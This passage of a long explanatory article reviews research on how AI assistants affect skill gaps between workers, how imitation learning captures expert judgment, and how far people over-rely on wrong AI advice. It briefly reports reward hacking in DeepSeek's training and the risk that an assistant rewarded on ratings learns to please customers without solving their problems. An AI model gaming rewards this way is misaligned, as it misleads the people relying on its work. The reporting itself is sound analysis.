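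| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists planned about equally well, and both groups of specialists beat the analysts who planned without it. Marketing specialists with AI also wrote articles nearly as well as the analysts, but technology specialists with AI scored 3.42, essentially the same as the 3.38 that technology specialists scored without it. The groups were small, and only some of the 12 analysts had AI, so the study can't show that marketers and analysts were truly equal. The technology specialists' failure to improve on the articles is more striking, because with AI they had planned about as well as the other groups.

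The researchers' explanation is that a person needs some knowledge of a field to make good use of an AI draft. François Candelon and Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, give examples in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (2026). Technology specialists often cut what they saw as marketing spin, made articles too short to rank well in search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to take action. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" These specialists could tell that the draft differed from their own writing, but they didn't know which differences mattered.

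In Harvard Business Review's account, many technology specialists instead pasted in the AI's text unchanged because they lacked the judgment to adapt it. It matters whether editing or pasting was more common. If the drafts were good, as IG's former head of AI transformation says they were, the technology specialists would have done better not to edit them. If unedited drafts also scored about 3.4, the marketing specialists must have improved them. Grading some unedited drafts would help settle the question.

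The choice of measure also matters. Rand reports that, across all the groups, writing an article took 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without it. If technology specialists saved a similar amount of time, a firm that counted articles per hour would have concluded that AI made them several times more productive. The support desk study relied mainly on this kind of measure.

### When the weaker group lost ground

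In the experiment with Kenyan business owners, the gap between the better-off businesses and the rest widened. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, covered 640 people who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and other small firms, according to Columbia Business School. Half of them could ask a business adviser based on GPT-4 questions over WhatsApp, while the others received training guides from the United Nations' International Labour Organization. The researchers then followed revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

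On average, the adviser made no detectable difference compared with printed guides. But it lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by over 15% among those whose businesses had been doing well. The difference between the two effects, almost 0.25 SD, is more certain than either effect alone. Because the comparison is with printed guides, the results don't show how the owners would have done with no advice.

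Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different advice. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could cost them money without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to act on suggestions that suited their circumstances. This is closer to a measure of judgment than anything in the support desk study, because it separates the advice people received from the advice they chose. Still, nobody assigned the owners to follow particular advice. An owner in trouble may cut prices out of desperation, or because she can't afford to follow better suggestions.

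Cruces and colleagues cite two other exceptions. In a study of more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced people, and in a university debating competition, participants with higher ability gained more from AI. The developer study seems to conflict with the Microsoft results, although the two studies differ in tools and methods.

Task complexity may partly explain why the results differ. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), rates tasks on how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much the parts depend on one another, and how much the worker must know about the setting. Novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so narrowing may be less common than the results suggest.

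### Three explanations for a narrower gap

One explanation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues favor, is that weaker workers pick up expert practice. At the support desk, that practice came from colleagues, but with ChatGPT, Copilot or GPT-4 it would have to come from the strangers whose text or code the model learned from. It may be excellent practice, but it is not the know-how of a novice's best colleagues. IG's tool was custom-made, which can mean anything from special instructions to training on a company's own articles, so it isn't clear evidence that top performers' know-how spreads either.

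Another possibility is that the tool does part of the work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices' gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", where people submit the AI's output unchanged. A simple averaging model shows how much this could explain:

output = (1 − a) × own skill + a × tool quality

Here *a* is the tool's share of the work, from 0 for someone who ignores the tool to 1 for someone who pastes in everything it produces. Suppose one worker has a skill of 40 and another has 80, the tool's quality is 70, and *a* is 0.5 for both.

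- The weaker worker's output is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55.
- The stronger worker's output is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75.

The weaker worker rises from 40 to 55 and the stronger worker falls from 80 to 75, so the gap halves from 40 to 20. Neither has learned anything, so if the tool breaks down, they go back to 40 and 80.

Taking one worker's output from the other's makes the tool's quality cancel out:

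gap with the tool = (1 − a) × gap without it

The gap therefore halves even if the tool is terrible. With a tool quality of 20, the two workers would produce 30 and 50, each less than they would produce without it, so a narrower gap doesn't show that the tool helped anyone. Each worker's output changes by *a* × (tool quality − own skill), which means that workers less skilled than the tool gain from it and more skilled workers lose. The pattern at the support desk was similar, although the best agents' slight decline there may have been mean reversion.

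The model can also reproduce the Argentine result. If the less educated group's average without AI is set at 0, the more educated group's is 0.548. The formula then gives both groups' scores with AI when *a* is about 0.75 and the assistant's quality is about 1.7 SD. This doesn't prove the model is right, because with two unknowns to choose, it could match almost any two gains. Having the assistant do the task alone would help test it. If the assistant scored about 1.7 SD, averaging would be a good description of the result. If it scored much less, people must have been adding something to its output.

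The last explanation is that the measure has a ceiling. Suppose AI improves two workers' output by 30 points each, but the scale stops at 100. The weaker worker goes from 40 to 70, and the stronger one goes from 80 to 100 instead of 110. The measured gap shrinks from 40 to 30 although the real gap hasn't changed. Graders can create a lower ceiling if they rarely give top marks. Cruces and colleagues found that scores with AI were still well spread out, so a ceiling does not explain their result. A ceiling is harder to rule out for the plans at IG, where all three groups with AI averaged between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5. Raters may have thought that a plan was either good enough or not.

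More than one explanation can be true of the same workplace. A tool might have a quality of 70 because it learned from experts. In that case, the experts' practice is built into the tool and benefits the customer, but the worker has not necessarily learned it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what researchers should see.

| What researchers could check | Expert practice reached the worker | The tool did part of the work | The measure has a ceiling |
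|---|---|---|---|
| Work by people who are better than the tool | Little change | Gets worse | May improve, but the score barely moves |
| Weaker workers' results without the tool | Better than before | Back to where they began | No clear prediction |
| A scale with more room at the top | Gap stays narrow | Gap stays narrow | Gap widens again |

In Argentina, less educated people gained far more when using the assistant than on the questions afterward. Even allowing for the difference between the tests, this suggests that most of the gain came from using the tool and that people learned a little from it.

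People can copy an AI's text and still use their own judgment, so the amount they copy is an unreliable measure of how much they thought. At Procter & Gamble, many people kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, while a smaller number kept none. People whose proposals consisted entirely of AI text had sent the tool 23.9 prompts on average, compared with 18.7 among everyone who kept any of its text. Some of them may have used their judgment to question and redirect the AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a later version of the model, answer the same problems from the instructions alone. Its answers were much more alike than the proposals people wrote with AI, so people had evidently contributed something. Finding out whether they made the proposals better would require grading the AI's own answers alongside theirs.

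None of these checks would show that the know-how came from a firm's own top performers. To test that, a firm could randomly assign workers either a general assistant or one trained on its best workers' records. The two assistants would need to score about equally on common tasks when used without a worker. If workers with the second assistant did better on problems specific to the firm, and still did better after both assistants were turned off, they would very probably have gained the top performers' know-how. If both groups improved equally, the best workers' records would have been no more useful as a source than the internet.

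### When gaps should widen

The averaging formula can't explain the Kenyan result. If both workers rely on the same tool to the same extent, the gap can only shrink. For the gap to grow, the stronger worker has to use the tool more or get something better from it.

Unequal use can widen the gap. If a tool has a quality of 90, *a* is 0.5, and only the stronger worker adopts it, that worker's output rises from 80 to 85 while the weaker worker's stays at 40, so the gap grows from 40 to 45. At Microsoft, weaker workers used the assistant more than stronger ones did, which would have helped to narrow the gap.

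In Kenya, both groups used the adviser but followed different advice. Suppose it makes two suggestions that sound equally sensible, one worth 90 and one worth 30. The stronger owner picks the good one and gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 85. The weaker owner picks the bad one and gets 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35. The gap is now 50, and the weaker owner is worse off than with no advice. Tool quality is no longer the same number for everyone, because what each person gets from the tool depends on their judgment.

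Gaps can also widen when AI takes over the part of a job that people did equally well. Suppose two workers each spend half the day drafting and half checking. They draft equally fast, but one is twice as good at checking. If AI does all the drafting and they check all day, the gap in how much they check each day doubles. If they had differed only in drafting, the gap would have vanished. Cruces and colleagues point to a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which the effect likewise depends on whether people who are good at one task are also good at others. In that model, inequality can change direction as AI improves.

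So a firm's skill gap should narrow most where the assistant's first answer is usually good enough to use, and widen where workers have to choose among plausible answers and bear the consequences. Better tools will move some jobs from the second group to the first. If the adviser in the Kenyan study had never suggested harmful price cuts, the weaker owners would not have had to recognize them. Until tools improve, people may need help choosing among ideas as well as coming up with them. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence human coaches can provide that help.

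## How much of an expert's judgment can a model learn from transcripts?

A better tool would spare workers some of those choices, but it would need a source of good ones. An assistant that learns from top performers' records gets them through imitation learning, which trains a model to produce the action an expert took in the same recorded situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the standard version, behavior cloning, as an ordinary prediction problem in which the model guesses the expert's next action from what came before.

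Developers first cut each transcript into pairs. In a support chat, the situation is everything in the chat so far, and the action is the expert's next message. For any situation, the model gives each possible action a probability, π(action | situation). Training adjusts the model's weights to make the following total, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log π(action | situation)

The loss is a sum over every recorded pair. A pair adds 0.36 if the model assigned the expert's actual message a probability of 0.7, and 4.61 if it assigned a probability of 0.01.

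Suppose 100 chats have the same text up to some point. In 70 of them the top agent next asks for the error message, and in 30 the agent goes to a password reset. The loss is lowest, at 61, when the model gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gave 0.99 to asking would have a loss of 139, even if asking was the right move in all 100 chats, because the loss measures agreement with the agents and not whether customers got help.

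Imitation can still capture some judgment. When a customer has already written that the whole office is locked out, a top agent will skip the question about colleagues. To predict this, a model has to use what the customer wrote. To predict experts well across many varied cases, it would have to respond to most of what they respond to. This works when the transcript contains both the choice and the reason for it, but transcripts often lack one or both.

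### What transcripts leave out

Experts often act on information they never type. Suppose a customer writes that she can't log in, and the agent sees on another screen that three of her colleagues logged in within the past hour. The agent goes straight to a password reset without asking whether her colleagues can log in. In another chat that starts with the same words, the agent sees that nobody at the company has logged in since morning, and reports an outage. The transcripts contain both actions but not the login records behind them.

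If colleagues had logged in recently in 70 of 100 such chats, a model can do no better than give the reset a probability of 0.7. An assistant that suggests the most likely action will suggest a reset every time and be wrong in the other 30 chats. A million more transcripts would only make that estimate more precise. Saving the account page along with the chat would fix the problem.

Transcripts also omit the options an expert considered and rejected. The agent may have thought of telling the customer to clear the browser's cache, then remembered that the customer uses the desktop app. The transcript would look the same if the agent had never thought of it. The system that Ekelhart and colleagues describe logs the assistant's discarded draft next to the worker's reply, so it captures one rejected option but not the reason for rejecting it.

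A transcript also can't show what would have happened if the agent had done something else. If every top agent passes a certain payroll error to a specialist, no one can tell from their transcripts whether a two-minute fix would have worked. Weaker agents may have tried the fix, so a firm that trains only on its best agents' chats discards some of its evidence about which actions fail.

Even with complete records, the training loss doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert just goes straight, which is very easy to match. If the learner steers during training and is scored only on agreement with the expert, it might therefore learn to drive off the cliff. At a support desk, failing to report a security breach may add no more to the loss than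 choosing a different greeting.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A model can predict experts well by relying on something that accompanies their actions without causing them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the windshield and dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light doesn't come on until the car brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical model trained on images without the dashboard learns to brake for the pedestrian.

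Something similar happened in a realistic driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. A model given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than a model without it, so a developer who tested both only on recorded driving would have chosen the first. But when driving, that model went only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

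The expert's previous action is such a common misleading cue that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats it as a problem in its own right. Chat assistants can be misled this way because their input includes the agent's earlier messages. A top agent who has looked into a login problem might write "I've checked your account" and then offer a reset. The agent writes this because they checked, just as a brake light comes on because the driver brakes. But a model can learn to suggest the message and then the reset even when nobody has checked the account.

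As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training a model that can work from many different sets of cues, finding the situations where its choice depends on which set it uses, and asking the expert what to do in them. If no expert is available, developers can run the model with different sets of cues and see which gets the best results. Both methods require information beyond the existing transcripts.

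### How small errors add up

A model trained by behavior cloning learns from situations that experts got into, but in use it faces situations that its own actions helped create. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can then compound. If the model asks a customer one odd question, the reply may be unlike anything in the experts' chats, which makes the model's next message more likely to be wrong too.

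Take a model with a 1% chance of error at each step of a ten-step chat. If each error affects only its own step, the expected cost is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 bad steps per chat. But in the worst case the cost can grow with the square of the chat's length. With ε for the error rate and H for the number of steps, the limit is roughly

expected cost ≤ min(H, εH²)

which here is 0.01 × 10² = 1 bad step per chat, or ten times as many.

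*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why errors grow with the square of the chat's length by assuming that the model never recovers from its first error. In a ten-step chat, an error at the first step spoils all ten steps, an error at the second spoils nine, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to about 0.53 bad steps on average. For a 40-step chat the sum is 7.2, so a chat four times as long has more than 13 times as many bad steps.

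How bad this gets depends on how easily someone can correct an error. Foster and colleagues discuss a measure of recoverability, which is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterward. An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, while deleting a payroll record could be irreversible. They also proved that if the expert follows a fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same situation, a model trained with the loss above can keep the total harm growing in proportion to length rather than to its square. But the proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's rule, which it can't do if the rule depends on a screen the model has no access to.

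At the support desk, agents chose and sent every message, so a bad suggestion that an agent ignored had no effect on the rest of the chat. An AI system that handles chats alone has no agent to filter out its mistakes. One remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert marks what she would have done at each step. As *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explains, the model then trains on situations that its own actions led to and can learn to recover from mistakes. Workers who correct an assistant's drafts produce similar data, if they know enough to correct them.

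### From copying style to copying reasoning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers mostly picked up its style. After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, the largest of these models used a list 81% of the time when ChatGPT did, up from 13% before. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the small models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the largest model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 20 to 15 after the same training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

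The researchers argue that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model bring out what it already knows. If the examples contain facts the model lacks, it may learn to guess. A small model trained on an expert's confident answers about tax deadlines could learn to sound confident without learning the deadlines. Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 examples of the same kind as the test questions raised the score from 20 to 27. A support desk with one stable product is closer to this narrow case.

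By 2025 developers could train models to imitate reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. A trace can include the false starts and rejected options that a finished answer omits. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these models did better than small models it had tried to train directly through trial and error. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that they learned to reason entirely by cloning R1's outputs, so imitation can evidently pass on more than style.

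But a model can copy the style of reasoning without the substance. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model trained on reasoning traces often revisited earlier steps and used words such as "wait" and "maybe", which could be signs of real checking. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), however, describes small models that repeat themselves and keep reconsidering until they fail to answer. The wording of the traces also matters a great deal. In *TraceForge* (2026), a small model scored about 60% on two coding tests after training on a stronger model's answers with the reasoning rewritten in the small model's own style. It scored 4% and 7% after training on the same answers with reasoning written by another method.

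In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) measured more directly how much a model gains from seeing the reasons for actions as well as the actions themselves. They trained a small model either on a teacher's actions alone or on the same actions with a short summary of the reasoning behind each one. The tasks included operating everyday apps for a user and fixing problems in software. During testing, the small model could reason for itself before acting.

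| What the small model learned from | App tasks solved, weaker teacher | App tasks solved, stronger teacher | Software problems solved, stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| Actions alone | 18% | 35% | 18% |
| Actions and short reasons | 35% | 48% | 28% |
| Teacher's own result | 61% | 89% | 88% |

The small model learned a good deal from actions alone, especially when the teacher was better, and adding short reasons helped in every setting. A firm could ask its experts for short reasons too, such as one line whenever they depart from the usual answer. These might be less useful than the AI teachers' summaries, which came from a record of their reasoning. People have to reconstruct their reasoning, and the expert tutors in Cho and colleagues' study seem to have left things out when they did.

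### When a model does better than its teachers

A model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models on games between players rated no higher than a set level. The models trained on games between players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500.

This is possible because weaker players make different mistakes. Suppose six of ten support agents would answer a question correctly and the other four would each make a different mistake. A model that copies them in proportion would be right 60% of the time, while one that always gives its most likely answer would be right every time. Developers can get this effect by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setup, a model can't beat its best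 teacher without lowering the temperature. But if the six agents share a bad habit, the model will suggest it to every user, every time.

The chess model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied. A firm that trains a model only on top performers could have the same problem, since there may be fewer random mistakes to cancel out. The researchers also stress that canceling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

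*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with fictional facts. Each of 100 simulated experts was right about only 20% of the facts, but their errors were independent, and a model trained on their writing got over 80% right.

Experts often share misconceptions, but a model can still do better than each of them if people write more about the subjects they know best, because good answers are then more common in the data. At Brynjolfsson and colleagues' support desk, chats went to whichever agent was free, so an agent who understood payroll wouldn't have handled more payroll questions than other agents. Giving successful chats more weight could partly make up for this. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model might combine facts when no single expert knows them all. One agent may know that a certain bank blocks automatic logins, and another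 that payroll imports depend on them. A model that has learned both could work out why imports from that bank fail.

### Learning from results

Developers can also keep only the records that led to good results. Kopiczko and colleagues had their stronger teacher attempt 500 software problems eight times each, then trained on the 2,970 of 4,000 attempts that succeeded. The support assistant's developers likewise had labels showing which chats went well. Selecting by outcome shifts the model from what experts usually do toward what worked. But it also favors lucky decisions and easy cases, because a hasty password reset looks like a good decision if the customer happened to need one.

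Reinforcement learning goes further, since the model tries actions itself and learns from the results. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), developers had a model write 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, without giving it any human examples of reasoning. They scored each solution against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (SD of rewards)

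Here rᵢ is the reward for solution *i*. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the SD is 0.43. Each right solution then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the right ones. These comparisons show the results of different actions in the same situation, which transcripts lack. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

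A support desk has no answer key and can't try 16 replies on the same customer. It could use simulated customers or reward the assistant for high ratings, but then the assistant might learn to please customers without solving their problems. DeepSeek's developers had a similar problem with general questions, for which the rewards came from a second model that predicted people's preferences. They found that too much training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task well, so they used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

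### Writing the know-how down

Experts can also write procedures that an AI system can consult without further training. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They gave AI agents "skills", which are folders of instructions that may also include scripts and examples. Contributors drew these from public sources or their own experience and were not allowed to include the answer to a specific task. Across 18 combinations of model and supporting software, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The benchmark's tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026), so older figures are not directly comparable.

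Three of the AI systems did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse when they wrote their own skills first than when they had no skills at all. Some of what they wrote was wrong but stated confidently. Poor content was only part of the problem, because the systems also failed to find some of the skills they had written, and the writing took effort away from the task. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring study, the model that wrote useful steps for novices had experts' replies to work from, while the systems in SkillsBench had to rely on what they already knew.

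Even the expert-selected skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. Among these failures, Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed one correct but cumbersome method without saying when to use something simpler, so the AI agents received a procedure without the judgment about when it applies. Adding more text doesn't seem to solve this, since the most comprehensive skills raised success by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones. Tests of skills also tend to make choosing a procedure easier than it is at work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from cases where someone has already picked the right skill for the task.

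### When judgment does get into the tool

A model can learn an expert's judgment when the records include what she was responding to as well as what she did, and when they cover enough cases where the usual answer would have been wrong. If experts make mistakes, either those mistakes need to differ from one expert to the next or the developers need a reliable measure of results.

The case of the customer who sees another company's invoices shows how demanding this is. The chat includes her remark, so the model has the information it needs. But the desk may have had only a handful of similar cases among many thousands of routine password resets. The firm would have to find those chats and give them more weight in training, preferably with a note from the agent on why she dropped the login problem. It would also need a measure of success that takes the breach into account. A chat that ended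 with a quick reset and a satisfied customer would score well on the desk's usual measures, and training on it would teach the model to ignore the invoices.

A capable general model may not need any of this, because it has probably learned from other text that one company shouldn't see another's invoices. The firm then has to avoid training that knowledge away. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained their small model on a teacher's full reasoning for app tasks, its accuracy on competition math fell from 75% to 69%. Mixing in some of the model's own earlier answers on other subjects, and penalizing it for drifting from them, kept its accuracy at 74%. To check for a similar loss, a firm can keep some unusual cases out of training and test the assistant on them before and after fine-tuning, without a worker correcting it.

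## Can less experienced workers tell when the assistant is wrong?

Even a carefully tested assistant will give workers some wrong suggestions, and someone has to notice them. Noticing errors is a different skill from producing a good answer with help. If an assistant is right in 90 of 100 chats, a novice who sends every suggestion unread will handle 90 chats well but catch none of the ten errors. To catch one, she needs a reason for doubt that doesn't come from the assistant, such as knowing that a customer should never see another company's invoices.

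Researchers sort cases by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Worker follows the advice | Worker rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the worker could have done better | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

People can get better at following right advice while getting worse at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw only an AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice based on each kind of data. The fuller display raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 43.8% to 35.4%. It made people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, but no better at telling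 the two apart. Overall, people with the fuller display made the appropriate choice in 66.9% of cases. These figures imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time, so they would have done better by following all of it.

A novice who has no idea of the right answer loses little by accepting a wrong one. In some experiments, people therefore answer before seeing the advice, so that researchers can measure how often they abandon a correct answer.

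### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science*, reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. These consultants could reach right answers on their own, so relying on AI could lead them to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven limit of what AI can do. Two tasks may look equally hard to a person, yet AI does one well and the other badly.

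All the consultants first did a task without AI, which the researchers used to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Both GPT-4 groups used the version available at the end of April 2023. The consultants had reason to try because good results could help their bonuses and promotion prospects.

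About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, which involved 18 tasks, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. GPT-4 was good at these tasks. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. Those who had scored in the lower half on the first task gained the most, another case of skill compression, but the upper half also gained a good deal.

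The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. The researchers and the firm had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and files.

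| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe work (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Right answer on the brand case | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the brand case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the brand recommendation (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved the brand case. Across the two groups with AI, the share was 19 percentage points lower, so many of those whom GPT-4 misled could probably have solved the case without it.

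The group with prompt training did best on the shoe tasks and worst on the brand case. The difference between the two AI groups on the brand case could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training helped anyone catch the error. The training covered how to use GPT-4 effectively and may have made people both faster and more confident in its answers. The researchers did not test why the trained group did worse.

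A manager reading the recommendations might not have caught the mistake either. Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations written with AI as more coherent, even when the advice was wrong. The researchers estimated that a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while a right one written without AI averaged 5.95.

The experiment is less informative about novices. Consultants with a year or less at the firm were right about 12 points less often than their colleagues, but this average includes people who worked without AI, so it doesn't show that newer consultants were worse at spotting GPT-4's mistake. The experiment also used only one misleading case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would struggle with it.

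Models in late 2026 are far more capable and could probably solve the brand case from the files alone, so the 19-point loss doesn't show how much consultants would lose today. But the consultants couldn't tell from the task that GPT-4 would fail, and a better model doesn't remove that problem. It makes fewer and different mistakes, so some of what workers have learned about the old model's weaknesses no longer applies.

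### When adding a person helps

Results like the consulting one appear in other tasks too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever did better in that experiment, people alone or AI alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few could have involved models as good as GPT-4.

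The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether an image shows a disease. In those tasks, people and AI together scored 0.27 SD below the better of the two working alone. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or a picture, the combination scored 0.19 SD above the better of the two, but there were so few comparisons of this kind that the gain could be due to chance. A worker with an assistant does both kinds of task, creating when they draft a reply and choosing when they decide whether to send a suggested one.

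Combinations of people and AI also did better when the people were good at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination scored 0.46 SD higher than the people alone, but when the AI alone beat the people, the combination scored 0.54 SD lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same setup for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who overruled the AI about birds must often have had good reason to, whereas those who overruled it about hotel reviews made the results less accurate.

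The likely explanation, according to the same analysis, is that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, a novice whose assistant knows more than she does would tend to overrule it at the wrong times. The evidence for this is indirect, because it mostly compares different tasks rather than experts and novices on the same task. The type of participant also made no significant difference to the results.

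These experiments may also underestimate what people could learn on the job. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, by about 0.34 SD, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback. Feedback also varies in the workplace. A support agent soon finds out whether a customer can log in, but may never hear that an answer about payroll tax was wrong.

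### Who gets more out of an AI agent?

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, recruited 93 American freelancers and paired them with agents such as Claude Code and Codex for 386 work sessions. The tasks matched each person's occupation and ended in a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, which AI graders scored from 0 to 100. The researchers then separated the person's contribution from the agent's with a simple model:

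score = agent's skill + person's skill + chance

Someone who scored well with several different agents would get a high skill estimate, because the agents could not all be responsible for the high scores. Agents also did the tasks alone, following instructions that an AI researcher had written. Workers in the top quarter for skill beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for workers in the bottom quarter.

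This contrast is partly circular. The researchers estimated each person's skill from the same sessions they used to see who beat the agent. People averaged only about four sessions, so someone with a run of lucky results would land in the top quarter and also win most of her comparisons. Even if all 93 people were equally skilled, the top quarter would win more often than the bottom one. Riva and colleagues therefore treat the contrast as purely descriptive. Estimating skill from some sessions and comparing results in others would be a fairer test.

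Low skill here means getting less out of an agent, not being new to the job, since participants had worked in their occupations for an average of 9.6 years. People with more practical experience of language models tended to score higher, as did those who showed more of a set of good habits in using AI. The number of messages they sent made no clear difference.

Trust in the agents, surveyed before and after the sessions, rose by 1.03 points among the less skilled half and 0.16 points among the more skilled half. Riva and colleagues suggest that trust may grow fastest in people who are worst at judging when an agent deserves it. But if workers in the bottom quarter do worse than the agent would alone, they may be right to trust it more. The surveys measured trust in general, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could spot a particular error.

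### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test this directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) did so with 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists. Ten were early in their training, and ten were near the end and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases, each with a written description of a scan's findings and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with the right estimate and one with an estimate that was far off, and each resident saw only one version.

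*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had a similar aim but used real mammograms. Its 27 radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
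|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues (what to do next for the patient) | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues (rating the mammogram) | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

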